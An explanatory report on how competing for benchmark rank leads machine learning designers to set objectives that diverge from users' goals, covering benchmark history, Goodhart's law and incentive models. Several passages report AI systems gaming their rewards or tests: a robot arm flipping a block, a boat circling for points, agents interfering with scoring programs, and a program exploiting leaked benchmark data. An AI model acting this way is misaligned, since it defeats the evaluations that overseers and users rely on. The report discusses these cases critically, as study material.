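# How competing on benchmarks can lead machine learning designers to set the wrong goals

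## Goals, training objectives and benchmark scores

Machine learning is a way of building software without writing out the rules by which a program reaches its answers. The designer, meaning the person or company that builds and trains the system, expresses a goal as a number to raise or lower, and an algorithm adjusts the system little by little to improve that number. Designers then compare their systems on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), a paper on how researchers choose benchmarks, includes rankable measures of performance in its definition of a benchmark. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score.

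A high leaderboard rank can bring designers customers, publications and jobs, which gives them a reason to choose a system's goal for its effect on the score. But the score measures only part of what people want from the system, so designers who compete for rank may set a goal that serves users worse than another would have.

### From a hospital's wish to a place on a leaderboard

Suppose a hospital wants software that reads chest X-rays so that patients with a collapsed lung get treatment in time. Timely treatment is the intended goal, which is what the people who will depend on the system want it to achieve. Nobody has yet put this goal into numbers.

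A company takes on the job. It collects old X-rays that radiologists have labelled "collapsed lung" or "clear", and it picks a training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers. Here the objective is a cost to lower:

cost = *c* × (missed collapsed lungs) + (false alarms)

The number *c* is how many false alarms are as bad as one missed lung. The company asks the hospital's doctors, who answer "about ten", so it sets *c* to 10. Real training lowers a smooth approximation of this weighted count of errors, because the algorithm has to calculate which small adjustments help.

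A benchmark maker, the person or group that writes a benchmark and sets its scoring rules, publishes 1,000 labelled X-rays, 50 of which show a collapsed lung. The benchmark score is accuracy, the share of images that a system labels correctly. Three systems enter, including the company's, System B. A system's rank is its place when the systems are ordered by score, so it also depends on the other systems' scores.

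| System | Collapsed lungs found (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Accuracy | Rank | Cost with *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 | 10 | 96% | 1 | 310 |
| A program that always answers "clear" | 0 | 0 | 95% | 2 | 500 |
| System B | 45 | 55 | 94% | 3 | 105 |

System A ranks first on the leaderboard, although it misses 30 of the 50 patients who need help. A program that doesn't use the image ranks second. System B, which the doctors would choose, ranks last. This happens because accuracy counts a missed patient and a false alarm as equally bad, which amounts to setting *c* to 1. The company can improve its rank without breaking the benchmark's rules by changing *c* from 10 to 1 and training again.

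Real medical benchmarks mostly use scoring rules under which a blank answer cannot win, so the gap is rarely this wide. Still, any rule that combines several kinds of error into one number has to weight them, and its weights may differ from the hospital's. The labels are another problem. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the usual accuracy measures only check whether predictions match labels, while decision-makers typically care about counterfactual predictions, or what would happen under a different course of action. A doctor, for example, wants to know how the patient would fare with and without treatment, and a label that records what a radiologist saw does not provide that, even when the radiologist was right.

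### What the designer wants, writes down and gets

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three levels of specification, their term for conveying to a system what its designer wants it to do. Their example is a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, namely that the mug reaches its new place within a certain time and that nothing breaks, including the mug. The design specification is what the designer writes, perhaps a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does in use. For the X-ray reader, the ideal specification is timely treatment, the design specification is the cost formula together with its training images, and the revealed specification is the list of patients the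 software flags on the ward.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines misspecification as the gap between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented. Under this definition, the implementation includes the training data and the choice of training algorithm. Bad behaviour alone does not prove misspecification, since a system can also fail to learn a goal that its designer stated well.

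These definitions work poorly under competition because they compare the stated goal with the designer's own wishes. A company that wants first place above all, and sets accuracy as the goal, has stated exactly what it wants. Under these definitions it has made no mistake, yet the hospital gets the wrong system. Misspecification therefore has to be defined as a mismatch between the goal the designer gives the algorithm and the intended goal of the people the system is for.

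Some mismatch with the intended goal is close to unavoidable, because designers nearly always have to write down a measurable proxy for it. Kenton and colleagues note that games are an exception. In chess, for example, a program can compute who won. Driving is more typical. It is often studied in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. The designer supplies a reward function, which tells the system what to pursue by giving a number to each situation or action. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) observes that no perfect definition of driving exists, but everyone agrees that hitting things is bad, so designers can at least reward a car for avoiding accidents. If that reward arrives only at the end of a trip, the car has little to learn from along the way. Designers then have a reason to add more frequent signals, each of which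 may differ slightly from what people want.

Proxies often work, and Rudner and Toner point out that machine learning has made much of its progress on tasks with good-enough proxies, such as predicting the next word of a text. They also describe a failure that was harder to see. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants from one to five stars and trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired. Amazon wanted to find strong candidates, but the goal it gave the tool was resemblance to past hires. After several months, engineers discovered that the tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

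An algorithm's interests are the goals its designer sets for it, and the term does not imply that the algorithm has feelings or welfare. Kenton and colleagues use "benefit" similarly in their definition of deception by AI systems, where an outcome can count as a benefit to a system if it means a lower loss or a higher reward, without ascribing intentions to the software. The X-ray reader therefore has an interest in whatever lowers the value of its cost formula. That interest is fairly close to the patients' own when *c* is 10 but further from it when *c* is 1.

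### How rank reaches back to the stated goal

Amazon's tool went wrong without any leaderboard. Competition gives designers another reason to prefer one proxy over another. A high rank brings rewards, so designers pick objectives that raise the score, but the score covers only part of the intended goal.

A high benchmark rank brings rewards because people look at rank when choosing between systems. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), benchmarks guide the selection and deployment of AI systems and so become a marketing tool, and their results circulate in settings far removed from the conditions that produced them. Researchers have a similar incentive, which grew as their field came to use benchmark results to decide which work counts. *Law Informs Code* (2022) describes benchmark performance as one of the main "objective functions" of AI research worldwide, using the technical term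 for the number that training improves.

Rewards for high benchmark scores can influence a team's training objective without any bad faith. A team may try ten versions of the objective, keep the one with the best score and never discuss what the other nine would have done for users. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) notes that researchers can end up gaming a metric unintentionally while they pursue the best published result. The same pressure can also benefit users, depending on what the benchmark targets. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits benchmarks with turning performance into an explicit target, which sustained effort can then often reach.

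*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* says that scores leave out the time a system takes to answer, its robustness, and its effects on third parties. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) goes further and says that harm lies in whatever the benchmark left unspecified. This claim fits the harms that nobody thought to test for, but it is too sweeping as a general rule because a benchmark maker can write a test for a known harm.

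Competing on benchmarks does not always lead designers to set the wrong goals. Buyers may ignore rankings and run their own trials, or a designer may accept a lower rank for a better product. A benchmark may also cover the intended goal so well that pursuing a higher score does not harm users.

The worry about benchmarks is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, though the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have made it earlier. *Building less-flawed metrics* distinguishes Campbell's point, that people exploit the metrics by which others judge them, from Goodhart's point about inference, that a statistical pattern may break down when the rules change.

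Both effects would appear on the X-ray leaderboard. Before anyone competed on accuracy, a high score was a fair sign of skill at reading lungs, because skill was the main thing that raised it. Once designers aim at accuracy, they can also raise it by lowering *c*, without any gain in skill, and a buyer who sees 96% cannot tell which they did. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that machine learning heightens the risk, since most current methods work by optimizing a metric and do so unusually efficiently. The law describes a tendency, though, and a measure may keep much of its value even when it becomes a target.

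Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures, and it can be low even before anyone competes on the test. If the benchmark maker had advertised accuracy as a measure of usefulness to hospitals, the claim would have been wrong from the start. Such claims matter because few people care about a benchmark's tasks for their own sake. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, ImageNet, an influential test of image recognition, matters because researchers take a strong result on it as evidence that a system can cope with many other kinds of images.

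### Leaked questions, exploited rewards and wrong goals

People who complain that AI companies "game the benchmarks" may have quite different faults in mind.

One problem is training on the test questions. If the X-ray company slips the 1,000 benchmark images into its training data, the system can score well from memory. *ARES-LSHADE* (2026), which describes a program for numerical search problems, came close to this by accident. A language model that helped design the program could see the benchmark's own data. An early version started its search from positions that the benchmark's files gave for the low points it was supposed to find, and it won on all 24 problems. The perfect result led the researchers to check the program and remove the component responsible. Outsiders often cannot make such a check. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath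 and gave only a verbal promise not to train on it. This is no evidence that the company broke its promise, but it gives outsiders little to check.

Training on the test task means preparing a system for the kind of question in a benchmark without using the benchmark's actual questions. It is milder than training on the questions themselves, and resembles a student practising on past exam papers. Whether it distorts a ranking depends on how much of it each competitor has done.

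A system can also exploit a flaw in its reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red block upside down instead. In a boat-racing game, a system that earned points for hitting green blocks along the course learned to go round in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Systems that work towards a benchmark score can behave similarly. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) explains that they search for any action that raises the score, including interfering with the scoring program if that is easier than doing the task. Krakovna and colleagues blame the stated task for such behaviour, not the learning algorithm. The designers of the Lego task wanted a stack of blocks but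 overlooked a loophole, and anyone who watched the arm could see the failure.

The remaining fault, which the rest of this report covers, occurs when a designer adopts the wrong goal because it scores well. The X-ray company does this when it changes *c* from 10 to 1. Testing on new images would expose a system that had memorised the old ones, but it would not reveal this fault, because the company's system stays accurate on new images from the same source. The software behaves as expected for the goal the company wrote down, so the fault shows only when someone compares that goal with the hospital's.

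*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) proposes automating the design of computer chips and warns of a risk in its own method. If the designers set the objective to scores on MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests for machine learning hardware, and those scores do not reflect real use, the method will produce chips that do well on the tests but deliver little to customers. To prevent this, the paper proposes optimizing speed, power use and cost together on varied real workloads, then checking whether customers use the chips.

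In *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, Gilbert (2021) uses a self-driving car to distinguish a wrong goal from ordinary poor performance. The car reaches its destination on time and without accidents, but it occasionally runs over bits of plastic and glass, which damages the car and possibly the road. Gilbert asks whether the car is doing its job badly or doing the wrong job, and criticises designers for piecemeal fixes that improve a narrow metric without much thought about what "better" means in context. Such fixes can help a system that does the right job badly. More data and longer training might also reduce both kinds of error in the X-ray reader, but wherever the software has to trade missed cases against false alarms, it will still treat one missed case as equal to one false alarm.

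## How benchmark scores came to decide which research counts

The X-ray company gains from retraining its software for accuracy only if first place brings some reward. When researchers began sharing test data in the 1960s, a good result earned them little besides the respect of colleagues. Grants, prize money, publication and investment came later, from people who had their own reasons for wanting a single number.

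In *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) traces the word "benchmark" to nineteenth-century surveyors, who carved marks into stable structures to record heights above sea level. By the 1960s, computer buyers were comparing machines on "benchmark problems", often by timing a task like the ones they needed done. Buyers who did this could see fairly easily whether the test matched their work.

### From punch cards to government contests

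In the late 1950s, several American laboratories were writing programs to read handwritten letters and numbers, but only a program's creators had tested it. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, made it possible to compare the programs. They asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Highleyman later offered a copy to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. The inventors of one method had reported 78.4% accuracy, but Highleyman and Kamentsky got only 19.6% when they tested it on the shared characters. One of the inventors, Bledsoe, then trained the method on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten. This was probably the first recorded use of separate training and test data.

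The dataset's two makers wanted to compare methods fairly, and a good score brought a method credibility but no money. Highleyman warned that the data were incomplete and that a formal standard would need more thought. Laboratories used the data anyway because they were available.

For decades, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had given a few leading AI laboratories large grants with hardly any conditions. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), its programme managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to assess the work they funded, and at meetings they judged a project partly by how nervous the speaker looked. Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its attraction for funders to that of schemes for turning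 water into gasoline.

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. Teams would write programs to transcribe recordings that the programs had never processed, and the team whose program got the most words right would get the grant. All teams had to share their methods. Another manager, Charles Wayne, ran the first round in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that estimates from recorded examples which words most probably produced a given sound. BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and this time the statistical method beat the rules decisively.

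DARPA chose the tasks to see what its funding was producing. A separate government body, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran the tests, so funders no longer had to rely on researchers' accounts of their own progress. Counting correct words was a crude measure because it ignored how much each word mattered to the sentence. But it settled a dispute that years of argument had not, and it stayed close to the intended goal, since people who want speech transcribed want the right words.

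Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) attributes an "AI winter", a 25-year slump in interest and funding, partly to the 1987 result. Koch and Peterson reverse the cause and effect, arguing that DARPA turned to contests because older approaches had disappointed and money was drying up. Their version is more convincing because they interviewed officials who had introduced the contests, and Orr and Kang also describe the contests as the way AI research won back DARPA's support.

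Researchers complained at first, and one compared the regime to being back in first grade, but many came to like it. Before the contests a laboratory might update its experimental results twice a year, but with automatic scoring it could do so every hour. Campolo cites the linguist Mark Liberman, who likened the cycle of training and testing to a gambling game and called it addictive. Researchers had come to value a better score for its own sake, and according to Orr and Kang, some laboratories joined the contests without any DARPA funding.

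### Netflix pays for a proxy

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a program that could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It wanted better recommendations so that subscribers would stay. As Orr and Kang recount, Netflix released 100 million ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. It kept one set of test ratings private, so that entrants could not tailor their programs to it, and showed every team's progress on a public leaderboard. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. Researchers came for the data as well as the money, since few people outside large companies had ever worked with such a large dataset.

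A team led by AT&T researchers passed the 10% mark in June 2009 and won the prize. Netflix never used the winning system. It combined 104 algorithms, and the company's engineers concluded that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it. Netflix had also started streaming films in 2007 and could now record when people paused a film and whether they finished it, so predicting what would keep them watching had become more useful than predicting their star ratings.

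Thousands of teams spent almost three years improving a proxy while it lost much of its value to Netflix, which had chosen it. The leaderboard showed neither this loss nor what the winning system would add. Netflix's engineers measured that before they adopted the system, so the harm to the company was small.

### ImageNet and the price of a record

Contests had meanwhile spread through academic computer science. Koch and Peterson report that state-of-the-art results (the best scores so far on a benchmark) gradually replaced new theory as what a paper needed to be accepted at the main machine learning conferences. A record did not guarantee acceptance, but it was harder to get a paper accepted without one. From then on, a benchmark could affect the career of a researcher who had never entered a contest.

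ImageNet became the most famous of these academic tests. Its makers, among them the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, collected well over a million photographs and paid online workers to label the objects in them. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues quote Li describing the project as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects", and note that the makers wanted ImageNet to be the definitive benchmark of their field. Li's team ran a contest on it every year from 2010 to 2017.

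In 2012 a system called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. AlexNet was a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple adjustable units. Koch and Peterson stress that little of its design was new, and it closely resembled a network from 1989. Its makers had found a way to train it on graphics chips, which let them increase the number of adjustable values from about 10,000 to 60 million. The result persuaded many researchers that larger networks and more data would keep raising scores.

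Winning now brought much more than a grant. Google, Facebook and other companies invested heavily in laboratories for deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, and hired leading academics to run them. A good ImageNet result also helped sell products. Raji and colleagues report that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on the benchmark to support its marketing claims.

### Language models and their shareholders

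Developers of language models now compete on much broader tests. GLUE, released in 2018, combines nine language tasks into one score to encourage systems that can apply general knowledge of language across many tasks. MMLU, a later benchmark, covers 57 subjects with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes that chief executives recite their company's MMLU score in presentations to shareholders.

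Orr and Kang describe how Google launched its Gemini models. It tested them on more than 50 benchmarks, announced the best results to date on 30 of them, and reported that Gemini had passed human performance on MMLU and outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4. Companies hope for the press coverage and investment that such results attract. Competitors then have to report the same tests if they want to claim an advance.

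The organizations that set the benchmarks have also changed. According to Koch and Peterson, companies and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks used across the field. Even without rigging the tests, a firm that both builds systems and writes benchmarks has some influence over which abilities its rivals must work on. DARPA sold no speech software, so it had no commercial stake in the results.

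### What the field gained and what it stopped rewarding

Koch and Peterson see benchmarks as a trade-off with real benefits. Early AI researchers had split into camps that disagreed about what intelligence was, and therefore about what would count as progress. Each camp could point to success on puzzles it had chosen itself. A shared test gave them all the same problem and let funders see who was ahead. It also let outsiders compete. Linguists had dismissed the hidden Markov model as "dumb engineering", and their opinion might once have kept it out, but on a shared test it only had to get more words right than other methods.

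Judging research by benchmark scores meant neglecting qualities the scores didn't measure. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of a system's accuracy against the number of examples it had trained on. A method that learned from little data looked good on such a graph even if another method overtook it with more data. Koch and Peterson found that tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these graphs. These tables give designers less reason to make systems that need less data, and no reason to make ones that are easier to explain.

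To see how far research narrowed, Koch and Peterson counted papers on five approaches to AI among 90,000 publications from 1993 to 2018. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013. Work on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank. The counts show clearly when the change happened, but not how much of it benchmarks caused. Koch and Peterson give much of the credit to graphics chips, large datasets and company money. Benchmarks mattered because larger networks dependably raised scores. When publication depends on a record score, the safest project is to alter the current best system slightly.

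In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with a speech that compared deep learning to alchemy because its practitioners could not explain why their methods worked. Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, answered that rejecting effective methods for lack of a theory was like looking for lost keys under a street light because it is easier to see there. LeCun had a point, and later progress has strengthened it. But the same criticism applies to researchers who work only on what a benchmark can score, since they are choosing problems that are easy to measure.

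Koch and Peterson think the question of which way of doing science is better has no answer. They concede that work on narrow commercial tasks brought the field closer to general AI than decades of free exploration had.

Campolo also hypothesizes that benchmarks shorten the period over which researchers judge their work, but does not measure anyone's planning horizon. Eighteenth-century writers used "the present state of the art" when discussing subjects such as navigation, and Campolo argues that the modern phrase still refers to the present, since it names whoever is top today. When scores on a benchmark approach the maximum, benchmark makers write a harder one and the succession of leaders starts again, without anyone having to say where it should end. The hypothesis is consistent with the hourly testing that Liberman described, because an idea that needs two years to improve any score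 will look like a failure in every test until then. However, many AI companies openly pursue general intelligence or superintelligence, and Campolo accepts that such distant aims exist alongside the pursuit of the next record.

### Critics of general tests, and a defence

Raji and colleagues object mainly to benchmarks that claim to measure a general ability, such as "visual understanding". Their title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. It has rooms for carrots and for things that tickle, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They find ImageNet similarly haphazard. Its categories include dog breeds alongside "New Zealand beach". About 45% of its images came from the United States, and only around 1% each from China and India. If its makers had searched in Hindi instead of English, even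 a word like "wedding" would have returned quite different pictures.

GLUE's makers chose its tasks just as casually. They asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down partly on practical grounds such as licensing. Raji and colleagues argue that doing well on these tasks shows only that a system can do them, because nobody selected them according to a theory of what understanding language involves. The averages that such benchmarks report have no such basis either. They treat equal gains on any two tasks as the same improvement, even though some tasks require more accuracy than others. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, while someone planning to eat a wild mushroom would want at least 99%.

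These objections concern what people claim a benchmark measures, and narrower claims would answer many of them. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks but have them test specific tasks in a stated context, as DARPA's did. Competition, however, makes it hard to keep claims modest. When a Microsoft system passed the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called it a milestone on the way to general AI.

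Critics also object to papers that report record scores and teach readers little else. Raji and colleagues quote a criticism from 1995 that benchmarks let researchers publish dull papers about small variations on existing methods. Peer review can make this worse, because a reviewer who knows little about a paper's topic can still check whether its score beats the previous one. Authors who expect such reviewers therefore benefit from having a record to report, which gives students who need a paper accepted at the next conference a reason to pick a project with a leaderboard.

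In an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt accepts the usual charges against them, including narrow aims, gaming and underpaid labelling work. But he argues that machine learning has advanced mainly through competition on leaderboards, so anyone who accepts that the progress is real must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. By the standards of statistics, they should have failed. Textbooks advise researchers to lock test data away and use it once, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and tested against it without limit. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. Even so, the systems that ranked highest on it also tended to rank highest on ImageNet.

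This is a strong reply to the claim that competition on benchmarks produces only empty numbers. It is weaker as an argument about causes, because there is no history of machine learning without benchmarks to compare with the actual one. The decades before 1987 come closest, but computers then were far too slow for the methods that later succeeded. The defence also leaves open whether benchmarks set the right goals. An image classifier that beats another on several sets of photographs is probably better at classifying photographs, but it may still balance different kinds of error in a way that no hospital would choose.

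Hardt is less confident about language models. Nobody outside the companies that build them knows what data they were trained on, so a model may rank high because its training prepared it best for the test. According to an October 2026 profile in Quanta Magazine, Hardt believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

### Researchers who distrust the rankings

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students, about who still acts on leaderboards when so many people know their flaws. Three worked on natural language processing (software for human language), two on how people interact with computers, two on computer systems and privacy, and one in another area. During the interviews, which lasted 30 to 45 minutes, each participant looked at a short guide to the two main kinds of leaderboard.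 One kind scores systems on fixed questions. The other, known as an arena, ranks systems by the votes of people who compare their answers.

Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight participants distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. One described a ranking as a way to narrow the search before looking further. Seven knew that companies can tune a model to a fixed benchmark, and seven wanted leaderboards to show what a model costs to use. All eight preferred arenas, although five said votes might be manipulated. One mentioned Meta, which had tested many private versions of its Llama 4 model on a popular arena and then entered a different version from the one it released to the public.

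The main finding is weaker than it sounds. Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, so they can hardly have relied on them much, and some may have formed their opinions while looking at the guide. The text also describes all eight as sceptical, but the summary of coded answers gives six. One researcher did all the coding, and Sadeghi and colleagues say that a sample this small cannot represent the profession.

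Seven participants chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues, which suggests that a high rank may win fewer users directly than companies hope. The pressure to compete came from reviewers, and only in language research, where all three participants said that reviewers expect a comparison with the best existing systems. Those who studied human-computer interaction or privacy reported no such pressure, and in the privacy researchers' field a mathematical guarantee counts for more than a score. Reviewers had asked one participant why a paper did not use larger models, which the participant's university could not afford to run. A researcher can thus consider a ranking worthless and still have to compete on it, because the person who decides on publication may disagree.

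### Mathematicians object to becoming a benchmark

In September 2026 the same conflict reached mathematics, a much older discipline. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. Thousands of AI agents worked in parallel for 88 hours, The Straits Times reported in *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Three days after the announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems but object to companies using those problems as a benchmark.

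Mathematicians set these problems to gain insight as well as answers. The declaration compares famous problems to landmarks by which a field can measure its understanding. Anyone who solved one had almost certainly found new ideas on the way. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. Solving problems was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for insight. AI companies want evidence of what their models can do, and for that purpose a correct proof is enough. The medallists fear that if solutions appear faster than anyone can absorb them, the number of solved problems will rise while understanding does not.

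This is Goodhart's law applied to proofs. Solving a problem used to be good evidence of new understanding because people couldn't solve it without that understanding, but it is weaker evidence once a machine can supply the proof. The declaration also criticizes rushed announcements that leave no time to explain methods or credit earlier work. The Navier–Stokes result had already led to a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying an approach that he and a colleague at Anthropic had spent months developing, and OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

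The declaration is a forecast by people who know the field well. It doesn't measure lost understanding, and a few months of AI results could hardly have made that possible. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September, but others disagreed in public. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that mathematicians have always built on theorems they had not fully digested. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can take in. Nguyen expects people to study the machine-made proofs that deserve it, and thinks the need to choose among them could be healthy. His reply answers the worry about long proofs better than the worry about incentives, since someone still has to want to study the proofs, and the prestige has so far gone to whoever solves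 a problem first.

M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters most but thinks they are too easy on their own profession. Universities count papers and citations when they hire, and young mathematicians learn early that their careers depend on publishing. Doğan finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it so efficiently. He wanted the medallists to use their standing to change what mathematics departments reward.

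## Why competing for rank pulls effort away from the intended goal

Doğan's complaint about universities has a long history. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 management article, Kerr (1995) observes that society hopes professors will teach well but rewards them almost entirely for research. Professors who neglect their students to write papers are responding sensibly to those rewards. Publications are easy to count and impress other universities, while good teaching is harder to document.

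Kerr also describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the company paid too little but usually kept quiet when it paid too much. New employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!", and the company ended up overpaying claims.

Kerr partly blames managers' fascination with simple, countable standards, which may work for highly predictable jobs but tend to fail elsewhere. Some people do good work regardless of the rewards, but this is just good luck for their employer.

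Boettger and Greer (1994) reply in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so they may have good reason to reward one and hope for the other. A benchmark maker could defend a narrow test on similar grounds if customers separately reward the qualities that the test leaves out, but not if customers also choose by the test score.

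### When a bonus does harm

Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent for work the principal cannot fully observe. Most older theories gave the agent a single task, so the only question was how hard the agent worked. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the agent several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Rewarding one task then also affects how the agent divides time among all of them.

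In the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both predictions can come true at once, and the harm from the neglect can outweigh the benefit of the extra work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that rewarding one measurable part of a job can pull effort away from the rest. In their example, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. A careless job is worthless to the homeowner, however quickly it is finished. For a fixed fee, the contractor will willingly work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for both care and speed. If the homeowner adds a bonus for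 finishing early, only the hours spent on speed earn extra money, so the contractor puts every hour into speed and the job loses its value. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to financial risk.

This result holds only when time spent on one task is taken from the other. When work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, the theory implies a larger bonus for the measured task. So a narrow benchmark can be useful if the work that raises its score also improves abilities it doesn't measure. Image recognition seems to have been such a case, since rankings on CIFAR-10 largely carried over to ImageNet.

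Customers, investors and reviewers reward a high rank, and a benchmark maker cannot remove those rewards. It can only change what counts towards the score.

### Choosing the weights in a score

Most benchmarks give every question equal weight. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's mathematics to work out which weights would serve society best. In their model, a benchmark maker publishes the weights, and a single designer then decides how to improve its system.

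| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | The designer's effort on each activity, such as pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text) or fine-tuning (later training on selected examples) |
| *A* | How much each activity raises expected performance on each test question |
| *C* | How much effort costs. The cost grows with the square of effort, so each further unit costs more than the last |
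| *y* | Performance on each question, which equals *Aa* plus random noise |
| Σ | How large the noise is on each question, and how far the noise on different questions moves together |
| *r* | How strongly the designer dislikes risk |
| *v* | The weight of each question in the published score |
| *w* | How much society values performance on each question |
| *M* | How easily the designer can improve performance on each question, taking account of costs |
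| *v*\* | The weights that serve society best |

The symbols *a*, *y*, *v* and *w* stand for lists of numbers, while *A*, *C*, Σ and *M* are matrices, or grids of numbers.

Each point of score is worth one unit of money to the designer. The designer adds effort to each activity until a little more would cost as much as the extra score is worth. The resulting effort is *a* = *C*⁻¹*A*ᵀ*v*, where ⁻¹ is the matrix version of division and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Multiplying this effort by *A* gives expected performance, *Mv*, with *M* = *AC*⁻¹*A*ᵀ. An entry in *M* is large when low-cost activities improve both of the questions it links.

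Society gains the value of this performance but bears the cost of the effort. It also bears the cost of risk, because a designer that dislikes risk needs a higher expected return before it will work towards an unpredictable score. Altogether:

net benefit = *w*·*Mv* − ½ *v*·*Mv* − ½*r* *v*·Σ*v*

The dot means multiplying matching entries in two lists and adding up the results. At the best weights, a small change in *v* no longer raises the net benefit, which requires *Mw* = (*M* + *r*Σ)*v*. Solving for *v* gives the main result:

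*v*\* = (*M* + *r*Σ)⁻¹*Mw*

Suppose a language model answers trivia questions and summarizes medical records. Society values a unit of performance at 0.2 for trivia and 1 for summaries, so *w* = (0.2, 1). Suppose also that each task improves by exactly its own weight in the score, without affecting the other, so *M* is the identity matrix. Without noise, the net benefit simplifies to *w*·*v* − ½ *v*·*v*.

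| Weights *v* (trivia, summaries) | Value of performance | Cost of effort | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), trivia only | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| (0.5, 0.5), equal weights | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| (0.2, 1), society's own weights | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The trivia benchmark leaves society worse off than having no benchmark, which would produce neither effort nor benefit. The designer still gains, since it spends 0.5 on a score worth 1. Society loses because the benchmark rewards trivia five times as strongly as it should. A benchmark with a weight of 0.2 on trivia and none on summaries would have a small net benefit of 0.02.

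If the tasks overlap, so that whatever improves one also improves the other half as much, the trivia benchmark produces a net benefit of 0.2 instead of a loss. If the tasks are separate again, *r* is 1, and luck adds noise with a variance of 1 to the summary results, using society's own weights brings a net benefit of only 0.02, while halving the weight on summaries brings 0.27. So even a benchmark maker who wants only what society wants should give less weight to a valuable task when luck has a large effect on its results.

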